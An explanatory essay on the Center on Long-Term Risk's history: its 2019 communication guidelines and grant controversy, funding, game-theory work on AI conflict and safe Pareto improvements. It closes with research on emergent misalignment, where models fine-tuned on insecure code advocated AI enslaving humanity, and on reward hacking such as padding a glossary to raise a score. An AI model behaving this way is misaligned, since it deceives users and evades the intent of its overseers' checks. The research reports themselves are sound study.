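Vollmer and colleagues meant their advice to cover blogs, social media, talks, books and scholarly publications. On balance, they wanted authors to "go beyond academic norms" and, where appropriate, to mention how widely effective altruists accept the opposing arguments. They suggested texts to cite, including Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of the far future. When writing about present-day suffering, authors could talk about quality of life rather than name a suffering-focused view. They could share riskier material with researchers in private documents. Vollmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to lie, and they wanted authors to put honesty first where it conflicted with cooperation.

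They were also planning a new definition of an s-risk, centered on the worst outcomes. Under the old definition, an s-risk only had to involve far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. A happy civilization with a million times today's population and a thousandth of today's suffering per person might have counted, because it would contain 1,000 times today's suffering. By its appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk was instead comparing the amount of suffering with what one should expect in the future anyway. As a result, people who hope for a large, flourishing civilization are less likely to see it labeled a disaster.

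Besides the danger of violence, Vollmer and colleagues gave self-interested reasons for following the guidelines. If others came to mistrust their community, they expected to be "excluded from the most valuable networks and work on AI alignment" and to find it harder to recruit exceptional people and attract large donors. If they followed the guidelines, they expected regular joint retreats with top alignment researchers, advice from senior researchers, and better access to large donors and the community's best talent.

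This is some of the most direct support for the isolation explanation in CLR's history, because people inside the organization said that distrust of their outlook threatened every form of transfer except citation. But this was a forecast, and they had a reason to stress the danger because they were asking supporters to hold back. EAF also said that before 2018 it had worked little with longtermists focused on extinction, and that its research had received less engagement than it could have. It did not test whether better or more finished research would have received more engagement.

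### What Beckstead asked of the other side

Beckstead (2019) wrote the companion text, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, in response to EAF's text. Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the career advice group 80,000 Hours endorsed the July 3 version, as did Ord and three other prominent longtermists. The document was private and intended for people who wrote about the long-term future, especially at these organizations.

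Beckstead asked writers to acknowledge that the future might go badly even if humanity survives, for example through conflict between AI systems, and to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. If an argument assumed that many happy future lives would be very valuable, or that future lives would be good on average, they were to say so. He also asked them to mention ways of reducing astronomical harms, and put this request in bold because it mattered especially to EAF. They were to do this only if they felt comfortable with it, thought it might help, had a receptive audience and also followed EAF's guidelines.

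| | Suffering-focused writers | Other longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Argue less for the view that the future will be bad overall | Acknowledge that a future without extinction could be bad |
| Disputed values | Include strong opposing arguments and, where fitting, mention how widely people accept them | State where an argument depends on valuing future happy lives |
| The other side's texts | Consider citing them | Mostly read them as background |
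| Limit | Honesty comes before cooperation | Truth comes before cooperation; no citing of work that does not merit it |

EAF's side gave up more, because it was to play down one of its distinctive conclusions, while the others were to mention outcomes they already considered terrible. One effective altruist raised this objection and thought people with suffering-focused views were in effect undermining their own position. EAF replied that the two texts made similar recommendations and that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists anyway. After reading both texts, the critic still saw a difference but accepted that the exchange might be fair. Authors who are asked to state that they value creating happy lives also make a real concession, because many texts on extinction treat the point as obvious.

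Which side gained more depends on one's goals. Someone who wanted research on s-risks could reasonably accept saying little about pessimism in return for a mention in the most widely read longtermist texts, but the exchange was probably a loss for anyone trying to convince people that suffering matters most.

EAF received some of the expected benefits early. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers in AI safety and strategy, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. Beckstead had invited some of the participants. In EAF's survey, participants rated the event as about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. EAF also got to comment on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

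### The grant and Knutsson's charge

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,000,000 over two years for EAF's general operations and some of its research. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the award under July 2019. Beckstead and Claire Zabel investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work could do harm unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work, though it liked some of the projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees to emphasize objectives that different value systems share. Open Philanthropy classified the grant as support for the effective altruism community, not as AI safety funding.

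Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, as CLR was then called, was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, sent him both sets of guidelines on July 18, 2019. Knutsson objected, and on July 29 he proposed that the institute remove him from its website. In October, Knutsson (2019) published a long essay asking whether the grant had served partly to silence pessimistic views about ethics and the future.

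Knutsson quoted a message in which Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and said that EAF would promote pessimism about the future and the topic of s-risks less than before. Knutsson gathered from conversations with EAF's managers that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without EAF's guidelines, and that he could probably get funding if he followed them. He also understood that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded.

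Three incidents troubled Knutsson. Torges had contacted a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar on whether extinction might be good overall, though Knutsson did not know what Torges said. Torges had also asked whether Knutsson would consider changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. Jonas Vollmer, the other executive director, had told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting a question online if the question had used the paper's phrase "world destruction".

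The paper argued that opponents of negative utilitarianism face the same problem. Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, would have to approve of killing everyone if happier beings took their place and nothing else went wrong. Knutsson therefore doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Beckstead and his colleagues had promoted ideas close to classical utilitarianism, and Knutsson thought they more likely wanted their own ethics to prevail.

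Beckstead's guidelines weaken that argument, because he warned his own side that its reasoning could also lead to extreme acts and recommended texts that argue against such acts. But EAF asked pessimists to argue less for the badness of the future, and Beckstead did not ask longtermists to argue less for its enormous value. Knutsson noticed a real difference, even if both sides sincerely feared violence.

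EAF reasoned that people who came to care about s-risks through its writing should also learn to cooperate and to reject violence. It had asked community members for comments, most of which were favorable. It also expected the guidelines to make large funders more interested in s-risks, and cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. After some community members asked for more openness, EAF published the guidelines in December 2019. It conceded that it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

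Several effective altruists criticized Knutsson's essay harshly. One thought guidelines against encouraging people to end the world were very reasonable. Others objected that Knutsson had published private messages and had not checked his claims or given the people he accused a chance to respond. An anonymous defender replied that academics should present opposing views fairly, but this exchange was mostly about the essay's other complaints, about syllabuses and individual philosophers.

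Knutsson wrote to Open Philanthropy on October 31 to ask whether the grant had depended, explicitly or implicitly, on the guidelines. According to Knutsson's (2019) account of the correspondence, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. Torges declined to answer similar questions.

The documents confirm much of what Knutsson described. Beckstead wrote one set of guidelines, contributed examples to the other and investigated the grant. EAF wanted less public advocacy of pessimism, and Open Philanthropy gave money partly to influence how its grantees approached the long-term future. No public document shows that the grant was conditional, and Knutsson's belief that it might have been is based on a conversation he does not quote. He inferred from what Beckstead and others had written elsewhere that the motive was to protect a rival ethical view. Knutsson said that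 he did not have conclusive evidence for everything he raised and did not accuse anyone at EAF of malice.

The guidelines may also have been stricter at first. EAF revised them after Knutsson's complaint and would not give him the July version again, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions.

The funder might not have needed to set a condition. A charity that knows what a large funder worries about can change its language before applying, and the funder can prefer the result without demanding it. Both organizations would then be telling the truth about their reasons, but pessimists would still have found it harder to get support for saying what they thought.

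### Caution and exposure

The agreement reduced one cause of the group's isolation but may have added to another, its limited outreach. In its appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had few ways of reaching people because it was careful in how it talked about s-risks. It left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. Its community grew only modestly in 2022. Staff had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable.

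By then some influential people outside CLR knew its work well enough to judge it. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in a testimonial for the appeal that he was glad someone was doing CLR's job. He had occasionally seen it make small amounts of progress, and would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on "obvious dead-ends". Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said he had learned a lot from CLR and considered its topics the most important ones for reducing future suffering. CLR chose these statements to raise money, so they are weak evidence of what others thought. Soares's is more believable because it is so lukewarm.

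### Who has paid for CLR since

CLR's accounts as a British charity begin in July 2021. They list the amount received from related parties (people or organizations with close ties to the charity) but do not name those parties.

| Period | Income | From related parties | Share | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £2.73 million | 81% | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £1.63 million | 54% | £2.01 million |
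| 2024 | £2.31 million | £0.47 million | 20% | £2.36 million |

The first row comes from the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022). Income from unrelated donors rose from £0.64 million in the first period to £1.84 million in 2024, but this may overstate the growth in outside support. Whether a donor counts as related depends on who runs the charity, and the chair of the trustees resigned in July 2023, so the same donor could have counted as related one year and unrelated the next. EAF also began to wind itself up in 2024 and passed donations on to CLR, which may have raised that year's income.

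In its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), CLR declares an affiliation with Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures. Macroscopic funds CLR, and CLR has advised Macroscopic on its grants.

CLR entered 2023 short of money. It cut its planned budget by 30% and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which together stretched its funds to six months. It needed at least $750,000 to keep going for nine months while it looked for a grant from a large institution, and its main fundraising goal was $2.17 million. According to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), it nevertheless ended the year with a surplus of just over £1 million, and more than half of its income came from related parties.

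The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made a calmer appeal in December 2025, seeking $400,000 to expand and to keep 12 months of reserves. It planned to spend the money on one to three experimental researchers, a conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing power. Grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation, with which CLR has ties, and the Foresight Institute had supported its experiments on what might make models spiteful.

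In October 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) named Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional donors. An earlier version of CLR's page began its list of donors with individuals who had pledged part of their income to effective charities. The British Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* lists no government grants or contracts for 2022 to 2024. Most identifiable donors therefore either share CLR's concerns or belong to the wider network around effective altruism and AI safety.

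### Whether concentrated funding makes a minority outlook costly

A few donors provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies about 55% of it, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about 25%, and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn another 8% directly. The fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn's donations. If he still provides most of its money, he and Coefficient Giving are the main sources of nearly nine-tenths of the total. The percentages are rough and almost certainly exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

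A group that displeases Coefficient Giving loses access to more than half the money in its field, even if every other donor likes its work. EAF was in a similar position in 2019. Open Philanthropy's grant came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000. In November 2019, EAF had enough reserves for 15 months, though these may have included some of the grant, so it could probably have survived a refusal, but as a much smaller organization.

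An unusual outlook does not always put off a large funder. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $7.7 million in a single grant, though MIRI's ideas were at least as strange to most people. But MIRI was a larger organization, and its goal of preventing extinction was much closer to the funder's own priorities. CLR's outlook seems to have counted against it because it was far from those priorities on one sensitive question.

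Open Philanthropy had reasons to be careful regardless of its size, since any donor may decline to fund messages it considers dangerous. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, in a discussion that touched on right-of-center policy work, accepted that donors can refuse causes that conflict with their values. But the commenter argued that a funder on which a whole field depends should be open about the niches it will not support. Open Philanthropy partly met that standard with EAF by publishing its ambivalence and the purpose of the grant, but not when Knutsson asked about conditions.

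Sympathetic donors protected CLR from some of this pressure. They kept it running through the shortage of 2023, whereas a suffering-focused group outside effective altruism might have found no large donors. The pressure was probably greater on individuals. Knutsson could refuse to endorse the guidelines because a university employed him. An independent writer who hoped for a grant from EAF would have had more to lose, and any essays that people decided not to write would have gone unrecorded.

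## How CLR's work on conflict entered cooperative AI research

People who followed EAF's communication guidelines could still study the worst outcomes if they chose subjects that also mattered to others, such as conflict between AI systems. In December 2019, Jesse Clifton began to set out a research program on such conflict in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

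### From threats to bargaining

The agenda started from s-risks, which could come from malice, accidents or conflict. CLR thought that threats by powerful AI systems might be among the largest sources of future suffering. For example, one AI might try to get resources from another that serves people who care about suffering, by threatening to create suffering unless the other gives way. If the first AI has committed to carrying out its threats and the second to never giving in, the suffering happens even though both would have preferred a deal.

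Someone with no special concern for suffering can study how such a deal fails. In a later overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed reasons why intelligent agents might fight even when an agreement would leave both better off. They may misjudge each other's strength or determination, be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a deal, mistake an innocent act for an attack, or make commitments that clash. They may also want to harm each other. Only this last would be an alignment failure, and the others could start a war even between AI systems that each serve their owners faithfully. Political scientists already knew these problems from human wars. For example, a state that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now, because the rival cannot bind itself to honor today's settlement later.

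CLR chose this overlap deliberately. A reader asked Clifton whether focusing on s-risks led to different technical goals, and worried that bringing in particular ethical views might exclude potential allies. Clifton answered that the focus did change what he would study first, but that he had tried to pick directions that people with other concerns would also find valuable.

That did not make the agenda a priority for those people. The editor of a newsletter on alignment research thought the agenda made sense for someone who considers s-risks far worse than extinction. For people with other values, the editor expected other technical research to do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about humans seemed more likely and easier to address. The editor had evidently understood the agenda, so this reaction fits the merit explanation.

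Another objection is that smarter systems will work out for themselves how to cooperate, so people should concentrate on aligning them first. CLR accepted that people with aligned AI assistants would be better placed to work on cooperation. But alignment may fail before anyone has such assistants, and even aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors. CLR wanted to understand bargaining at least well enough to avoid building in behavior that would later prevent agreement.

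CLR also restated the problem for machine learning researchers. Many studies of cooperation in that field used games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. Julian Stastny and colleagues looked at games with several, such as one in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. They paired agents from separate training runs of an algorithm called LOLA. The agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but often failed to coordinate on a concert. Agents from different companies could have the same trouble, since nobody trains them together.

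### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements also began as a defense against threats. At CLR, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann had developed the *surrogate goal*. An agent adopts an extra goal, such as keeping anyone from pressing a harmless button, and takes threats against that goal as seriously as threats against what it really cares about. An extortionist can then threaten to press the button and expect the same response, but carrying out the threat would do little harm.

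Oesterheld later generalized the idea with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describes two imaginary countries that both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. A country does better with an army whatever the other does, so by default both will raise one.

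The two parliaments can instead tell their delegates not to use the armies and to treat a clash between unarmed delegates as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face the same choice with the same perceived stakes, so they should clash exactly when they would otherwise have gone to war, but the clash is harmless. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise a country could gain by sending its army.

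Suppose that the delegates clash with probability 0.2 and that each side then loses 8. If they bargain exactly as before but settle a clash through a substitute that costs each side 1, the expected losses are

$$\text{default: } 0.2 \times 8 = 1.6 \qquad \text{substitute: } 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$$

The formal definition does not need the probability. Let $\Gamma$ be the original game, $\Gamma^s$ the game that the players tell their delegates to play, $\Pi$ the outcome the delegates reach and $\mathbf{u}$ the players' real payoffs. Then $\Gamma^s$ is a safe Pareto improvement if, with certainty and for every player,

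$$\mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge \mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma))$$

This is useful because many games have several stable outcomes, and there is no agreed way to tell which one rational players would reach. In the desert example, Oesterheld and Conitzer needed to assume only that the delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

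The improvement is safe only if bargaining behavior does not change. Suppose that the two sides split 10 evenly whenever they don't clash. Each then expects $0.8 \times 5 - 1.6 = 2.4$ by default and $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 = 3.8$ with the substitute. Now suppose that cheap clashes make one delegate bolder, so that it gets 7 of the 10, while clashes remain as frequent as before. The other side expects

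$$0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 = 2.2$$

which is less than it had at the start, even though clashes have become much cheaper.

It is hard to guarantee that the arrangement makes nobody bolder. A delegate has to react to the substitute as if it were a loss of 8 when everyone knows that it is a loss of 1. The parties may also raise their demands beforehand because they expect the arrangement to protect them, much as an insured driver may take more risks. In a newer agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open question and considers two conditions: that a party's demands should not depend on whether the other side takes part, and that they should not depend on whether the party expects the other side to take part. The order of events could also matter, because an agent that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands has something to lose from excessive ones, while an agent that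 sets them first, knowing that a successor will have the surrogate goal, may not.

Oesterheld has raised the separate difficulty that even if an arrangement is better than the default way of bargaining, rational players might prefer some third option to both. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied when players would choose such an arrangement. Their players submit programs that can respond to each other's code. If the programs would otherwise end in conflict, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Under mild conditions on what the players believe, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate in this way. Under similar conditions, players can also avoid ending up worse off than if they had given in completely.

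In some games, the players can avoid the pretense by changing the real payoffs in proportion. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. If both dare, each loses 9. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, but would never choose to, because conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing.

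The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead, and to replace each payoff $v$ with $0.5v + 2.5$. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 3 and −9 becomes −2. Each difference between payoffs is half as large as before, so neither driver has a reason to choose differently. To produce most of these payoffs, the second driver concedes and the two divide the resulting 8. If both wrote "dare", they draw lots between crashing and swerving, with a crash probability of 5/12:

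$$\tfrac{5}{12} \times (-9) + \tfrac{7}{12} \times 3 = -2$$

The drivers must therefore be able to commit to a real crash, which is a demanding requirement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

### The foundation and its main donor

In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. CLR said in its appeal for 2023 that it had helped to build up the field, but it did not create the field alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gave the field its name and a much broader motive, starting from problems such as driving on highways, scheduling meetings and preparing for pandemics. In *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, the foundation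 says that two papers co-written by Graepel, a Google DeepMind scientist, launched the field.

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from CLR's donor Macroscopic Ventures, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. An archived page from 2021 lists the foundation's five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, a specialist in AI governance; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on law and AI; Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic; and Ruairi Donnelly. By the end of 2022, Donnelly was also chairing CLR's board.

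Others later moved between the organizations. Stefan Torges, who had helped run EAF and launched CLR's fellowship, became managing director of Macroscopic, according to Forethought's *Stefan Torges*. Clifton led CLR until January 2025, then became a grantmaker at Macroscopic and a trustee of the foundation.

In its statement on the gift, the donor described its aim as improving "the quality of life of future generations", which almost anyone could support, and did not mention suffering. But its other interests were closer to CLR's. In a job advertisement, Macroscopic Ventures lists AI welfare, animal welfare and reducing risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors alongside cooperative AI, and CLR has also supported work on malevolence and on concern for digital minds. The foundation's main donor therefore seems to have shared much of CLR's outlook.

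The trustees are more varied. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists six, including Horvitz, two Google DeepMind scientists and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Clifton is the only one it links to the donor. But the foundation's 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, included building "a diversified funding base" among the duties, so it was probably not yet independent of Macroscopic.

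Its grants took the subject into universities. By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12, all to university researchers. Some of them were:

| University | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab |
| Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation by language models |
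| MIT | $134,175 | A contest in cooperating with unfamiliar partners, run by Dylan Hadfield-Menell |
| Cornell | $123,682 | A definition of intention, including shared intention |

None of the 12 summaries mentions suffering or s-risks. The closest is the summary for Conitzer's lab, which mentions avoiding "catastrophic cooperation failure". According to the EA Forum page *Polaris Ventures*, Macroscopic committed a further $3 million directly to Carnegie Mellon to help establish the lab. Oesterheld and Conitzer both listed the lab as their affiliation on the safe Pareto improvement paper.

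It is difficult to tell whether university researchers took up cooperation between AI systems because they found the questions good, because grants were available, or for both reasons. CLR had restated its concern about conflict in the language of game theory, which should have made it easier to follow, and at about the same time a sympathetic donor offered large sums for work on the subject.

### Who builds on the work

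Research on safe Pareto improvements has reached mainstream venues. The first paper, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, appeared at AAMAS, an established conference on multi-agent systems, and then in that field's journal. The US National Science Foundation lists the paper under one of its awards, so public money helped support the work. The listing gives only an award number, which is weak evidence that the agency chose to support this particular idea.

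The group of people writing on the subject has stayed small. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's survey of earlier work lists four papers by six people. Four of the six people, Oesterheld, Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé, had worked at CLR. Of the other two, Nathaniel Sauerberg contributed to CLR's newer agenda, and Conitzer's lab received money from Macroscopic. The same people have extended the theory. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies it to someone who decides which game others will play, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) applies it to commitments that can be checked only afterward. Referees outside this group judged some of the papers worth publishing, but few researchers without a tie to CLR or its donors seem to have built on them.

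The introduction to the newest paper, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, is about players who cannot agree on how a game would otherwise end. It mentions neither suffering nor AI, so a reader would not guess where the idea came from.

CLR's broader concern with conflict has spread further. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which treats conflict as one of several dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, along with collusion, unstable group behavior and new security weaknesses. The report was one of three papers that inspired a $10 million research fund in 2026. The foundation's call for proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, names 13 works on which those papers build, including Clifton's agenda and a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld. The call does not mention s-risks. Its list acknowledges CLR's work, but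 this doesn't show that anyone needed that work.

The fund's other backers, which include Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and the British government research agency ARIA, are further from CLR's outlook. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that millions of agents from different organizations will soon negotiate and trade with each other, while most safety tests still examine one model at a time. One of the fund's four priorities is to test the systems agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments. Commitments were central to CLR's agenda in 2019, but by 2026 companies that deployed agents had their own reasons to worry about commitments, so these funders might have come to the subject without CLR.

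### Cooperation without communication

CLR also studies agents that cannot communicate, perhaps because they live in distant parts of the universe. Two such agents might still cooperate if they reason alike, since each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. This is called *acausal cooperation* because neither agent causally affects the other.

Suppose that each agent can pursue only its own goal, which is worth 3 to itself and nothing to the other, or a compromise, which is worth 2 to each of them. Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent compromises if this one does, and $q$ the probability that it compromises if this one does not. The expected values are

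$$\text{compromise: } 2 + 2p \qquad \text{own goal: } 3 + 2q$$

Compromise is better when $p - q$ is greater than 0.5. Someone who accepts causal decision theory will set $p$ equal to $q$, because neither agent's choice affects the other's, and so will never compromise. Someone who counts their choice as evidence of the other's may conclude that, if the universe contains very many similar agents, they should perhaps act on a mixture of all those agents' values, with little weight on their own. CLR has concluded from this that even an aligned AI should be able to cooperate with agents whose values differ from its own.

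This research has stayed much closer to its original community. At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that two of its researchers had accumulated many unpublished ideas, mostly on this subject. It had discussed such topics with people at Open Philanthropy and MIRI. In 2025 it wrote up earlier internal work on avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade, but for "our collaborators in the acausal safety community". One exception came in 2019, when William MacAskill, the critic of functional decision theory, joined Oesterheld and three others in a working paper arguing that altruists should follow acausal theories even if they think them less likely to be right, because so much more is at stake if such theories are true.

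Distrust of CLR's ethics does not explain the difference between the two subjects, because acausal cooperation needs no suffering-focused premise and CLR recommended the research to longtermists in general. But acausal cooperation does require a disputed theory of choice and a belief in distant agents who reason similarly, whereas an economist can work on bargaining with standard tools. That favors the merit explanation, though CLR also caused some of the isolation itself, because outsiders cannot weigh or cite unpublished ideas.

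Where CLR published its work on conflict may also have mattered. CLR reported that its 2022 series of forum posts on when technical work could reduce conflict between AI systems "didn't get much engagement". The forum's readers were the people most familiar with CLR's vocabulary, but game theorists may have been a better audience for the subject.

### What happened to the questions about suffering

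The foundation kept some of CLR's concerns but described them in neutral language. It wants to favor abilities that help cooperation over those that people can also use for harm. It warns that an AI able to commit to a fair agreement may also be able to commit to a coercive threat, a problem researchers can work on without having heard of s-risks.

Researchers' ethical motives still affect which problems they work on first. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ordinary failures to agree will reduce welfare by 100 units in total, and that carried-out threats will cause suffering equivalent to a loss of 50 units. A researcher who wants to reduce the total loss and can solve only one of these problems will choose the ordinary failures. One who gives that suffering three times as much weight will choose the threats, because they then count as a loss of 150. CLR acknowledged that preventing catastrophic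 conflict was more clearly important from a suffering-focused view than from mainstream longtermism.

The questions most at risk of neglect are about the kinds of harm a badly aligned AI might want to do. CLR asked how AI systems could come to want to hurt others in ways that cause vast suffering, and suggested studying how spite and the urge to punish evolved in people. It found very little technical work elsewhere on preventing this kind of misalignment and expected that to continue. None of the foundation's first 12 listed grants was for this question, though it later paid for some of CLR's experiments on spite. The neglect may also have had little to do with dropping the ethical motive, because the question is speculative and there was not much to experiment on until language models improved.

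CLR is now trying to interest AI companies in safe Pareto improvements, and its newer agenda refers to "catastrophic cooperation failures between powerful AIs". It plans to write for technical staff who may not know the relevant game theory, and it means to start with requests that are easy to meet. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. A company could see the point of that exception without a suffering-focused outlook, but it would have to believe that such a war was possible and that an exception to a safety rule would not create a new danger.

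## How CLR's experiments on language models reached the large AI companies

Staff at two of the largest AI companies have already used results from CLR's experiments on language models, another part of its work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans*, CLR decided in February 2025 to put most of its research effort into an "externally legible empirical agenda" on these models. Many promising ways to reduce s-risks depended on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers, so CLR wanted to build expertise and form working relationships with them. It hoped to be known by the end of the year as a leader in one area of research.

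CLR was still deciding whether to study model personas, the behavior of models in long interactions with each other, or AI assistants for strategy research. It planned to choose partly by how many opportunities each subject offered for outside collaboration. It settled on personas, so some of the later interest from outsiders followed from how CLR had chosen the subject.

### Why CLR studies malicious personas

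*A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), argues that the traits of a persona tend to occur together. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which a character who threatens people may also lie and gloat. If later training rewards one of these habits, the model may pick up the others. This matters to developers because they can train models in only a limited range of situations and need good behavior to carry over to the rest.

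CLR also cares about malicious personas because powerful people who were sadistic or spiteful have caused a great deal of suffering, and powerful AI systems with similar traits could do much more harm. An AI indifferent to people might kill everyone, but CLR thinks one that wants to hurt them could do something far worse. It therefore considers research on malicious personas more relevant to s-risks than other AI safety research agendas. A researcher with no interest in s-risks may still want the same experiments, for example to prevent a coding assistant from sabotaging its users' work.

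CLR admits that the research may not apply to much more capable systems. Heavy training might push them all toward the same useful habits, such as acquiring resources, whatever persona they started with. Their personas might also be unlike anything human. One reader asked how researchers would decide which personas matter, since the training data contain far too many to study.

### Emergent misalignment

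CLR's best-known result on personas came from a collaboration that must have begun before the new plan, because the preprint appeared in the same month as the plan. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and seven colleagues studied fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In their examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code without mentioning its security flaws. None of the examples were about politics, violence or AI.

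After this training, OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a press summary by Nature Asia. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others offered violent advice. Nature Asia also reports the effect in other models, including one from Alibaba. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

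Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on similar examples with secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes apparently did not either, which suggested that what the assistant seemed to intend mattered more than the code itself. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1, a newer model, did become misaligned after the educational training, but the misalignment appeared only when the test questions contained cues from the training examples.

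CLR was one of several partners on the paper. Niels Warncke, who now leads CLR's experiments, was a co-author. Later papers list Betley and the senior author, Owain Evans, at the research group Truthful AI, and another co-author at Warsaw University of Technology. Daniel Tan, a doctoral student at University College London, joined CLR's staff later in 2025. The paper appeared at ICML that year and in *Nature* in January 2026, according to CLR's *Publications* page. Its title in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describes the finding without using the new term.

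*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), a follow-up, used examples closer to an everyday problem in AI training: *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Mia Taylor, CLR's research director until that August, worked on it with Betley, Evans and two others. In one example, a user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms will count as better, and the assistant pads the list by defining "Equity" and then "Company Equity". Although the tasks were harmless, training on these examples again led to misaligned behavior elsewhere, while training on similar examples without the cheating did not.

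The size of the effect depends on the model. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained three open models on such data and then asked them general questions under prompts that described the bad behavior. Misaligned answers rose from 12% to 30% in Qwen, but only from 11.8% to 12.7% in Gemma. OLMo gave none before or after.

### Inoculation prompting

CLR then led work on a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, which means asking for the unwanted behavior during training and leaving the request out afterward. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it by training GPT-4.1 on math answers written in all-caps Spanish. A model trained in the ordinary way picked up both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though it still often used capitals.

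Their explanation is that training changes a model less when an example doesn't surprise it. A standard measure of surprise is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the example. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 by default and 0.9 when told to:

$$\text{without the request: } -\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9 \qquad \text{with the request: } -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$$

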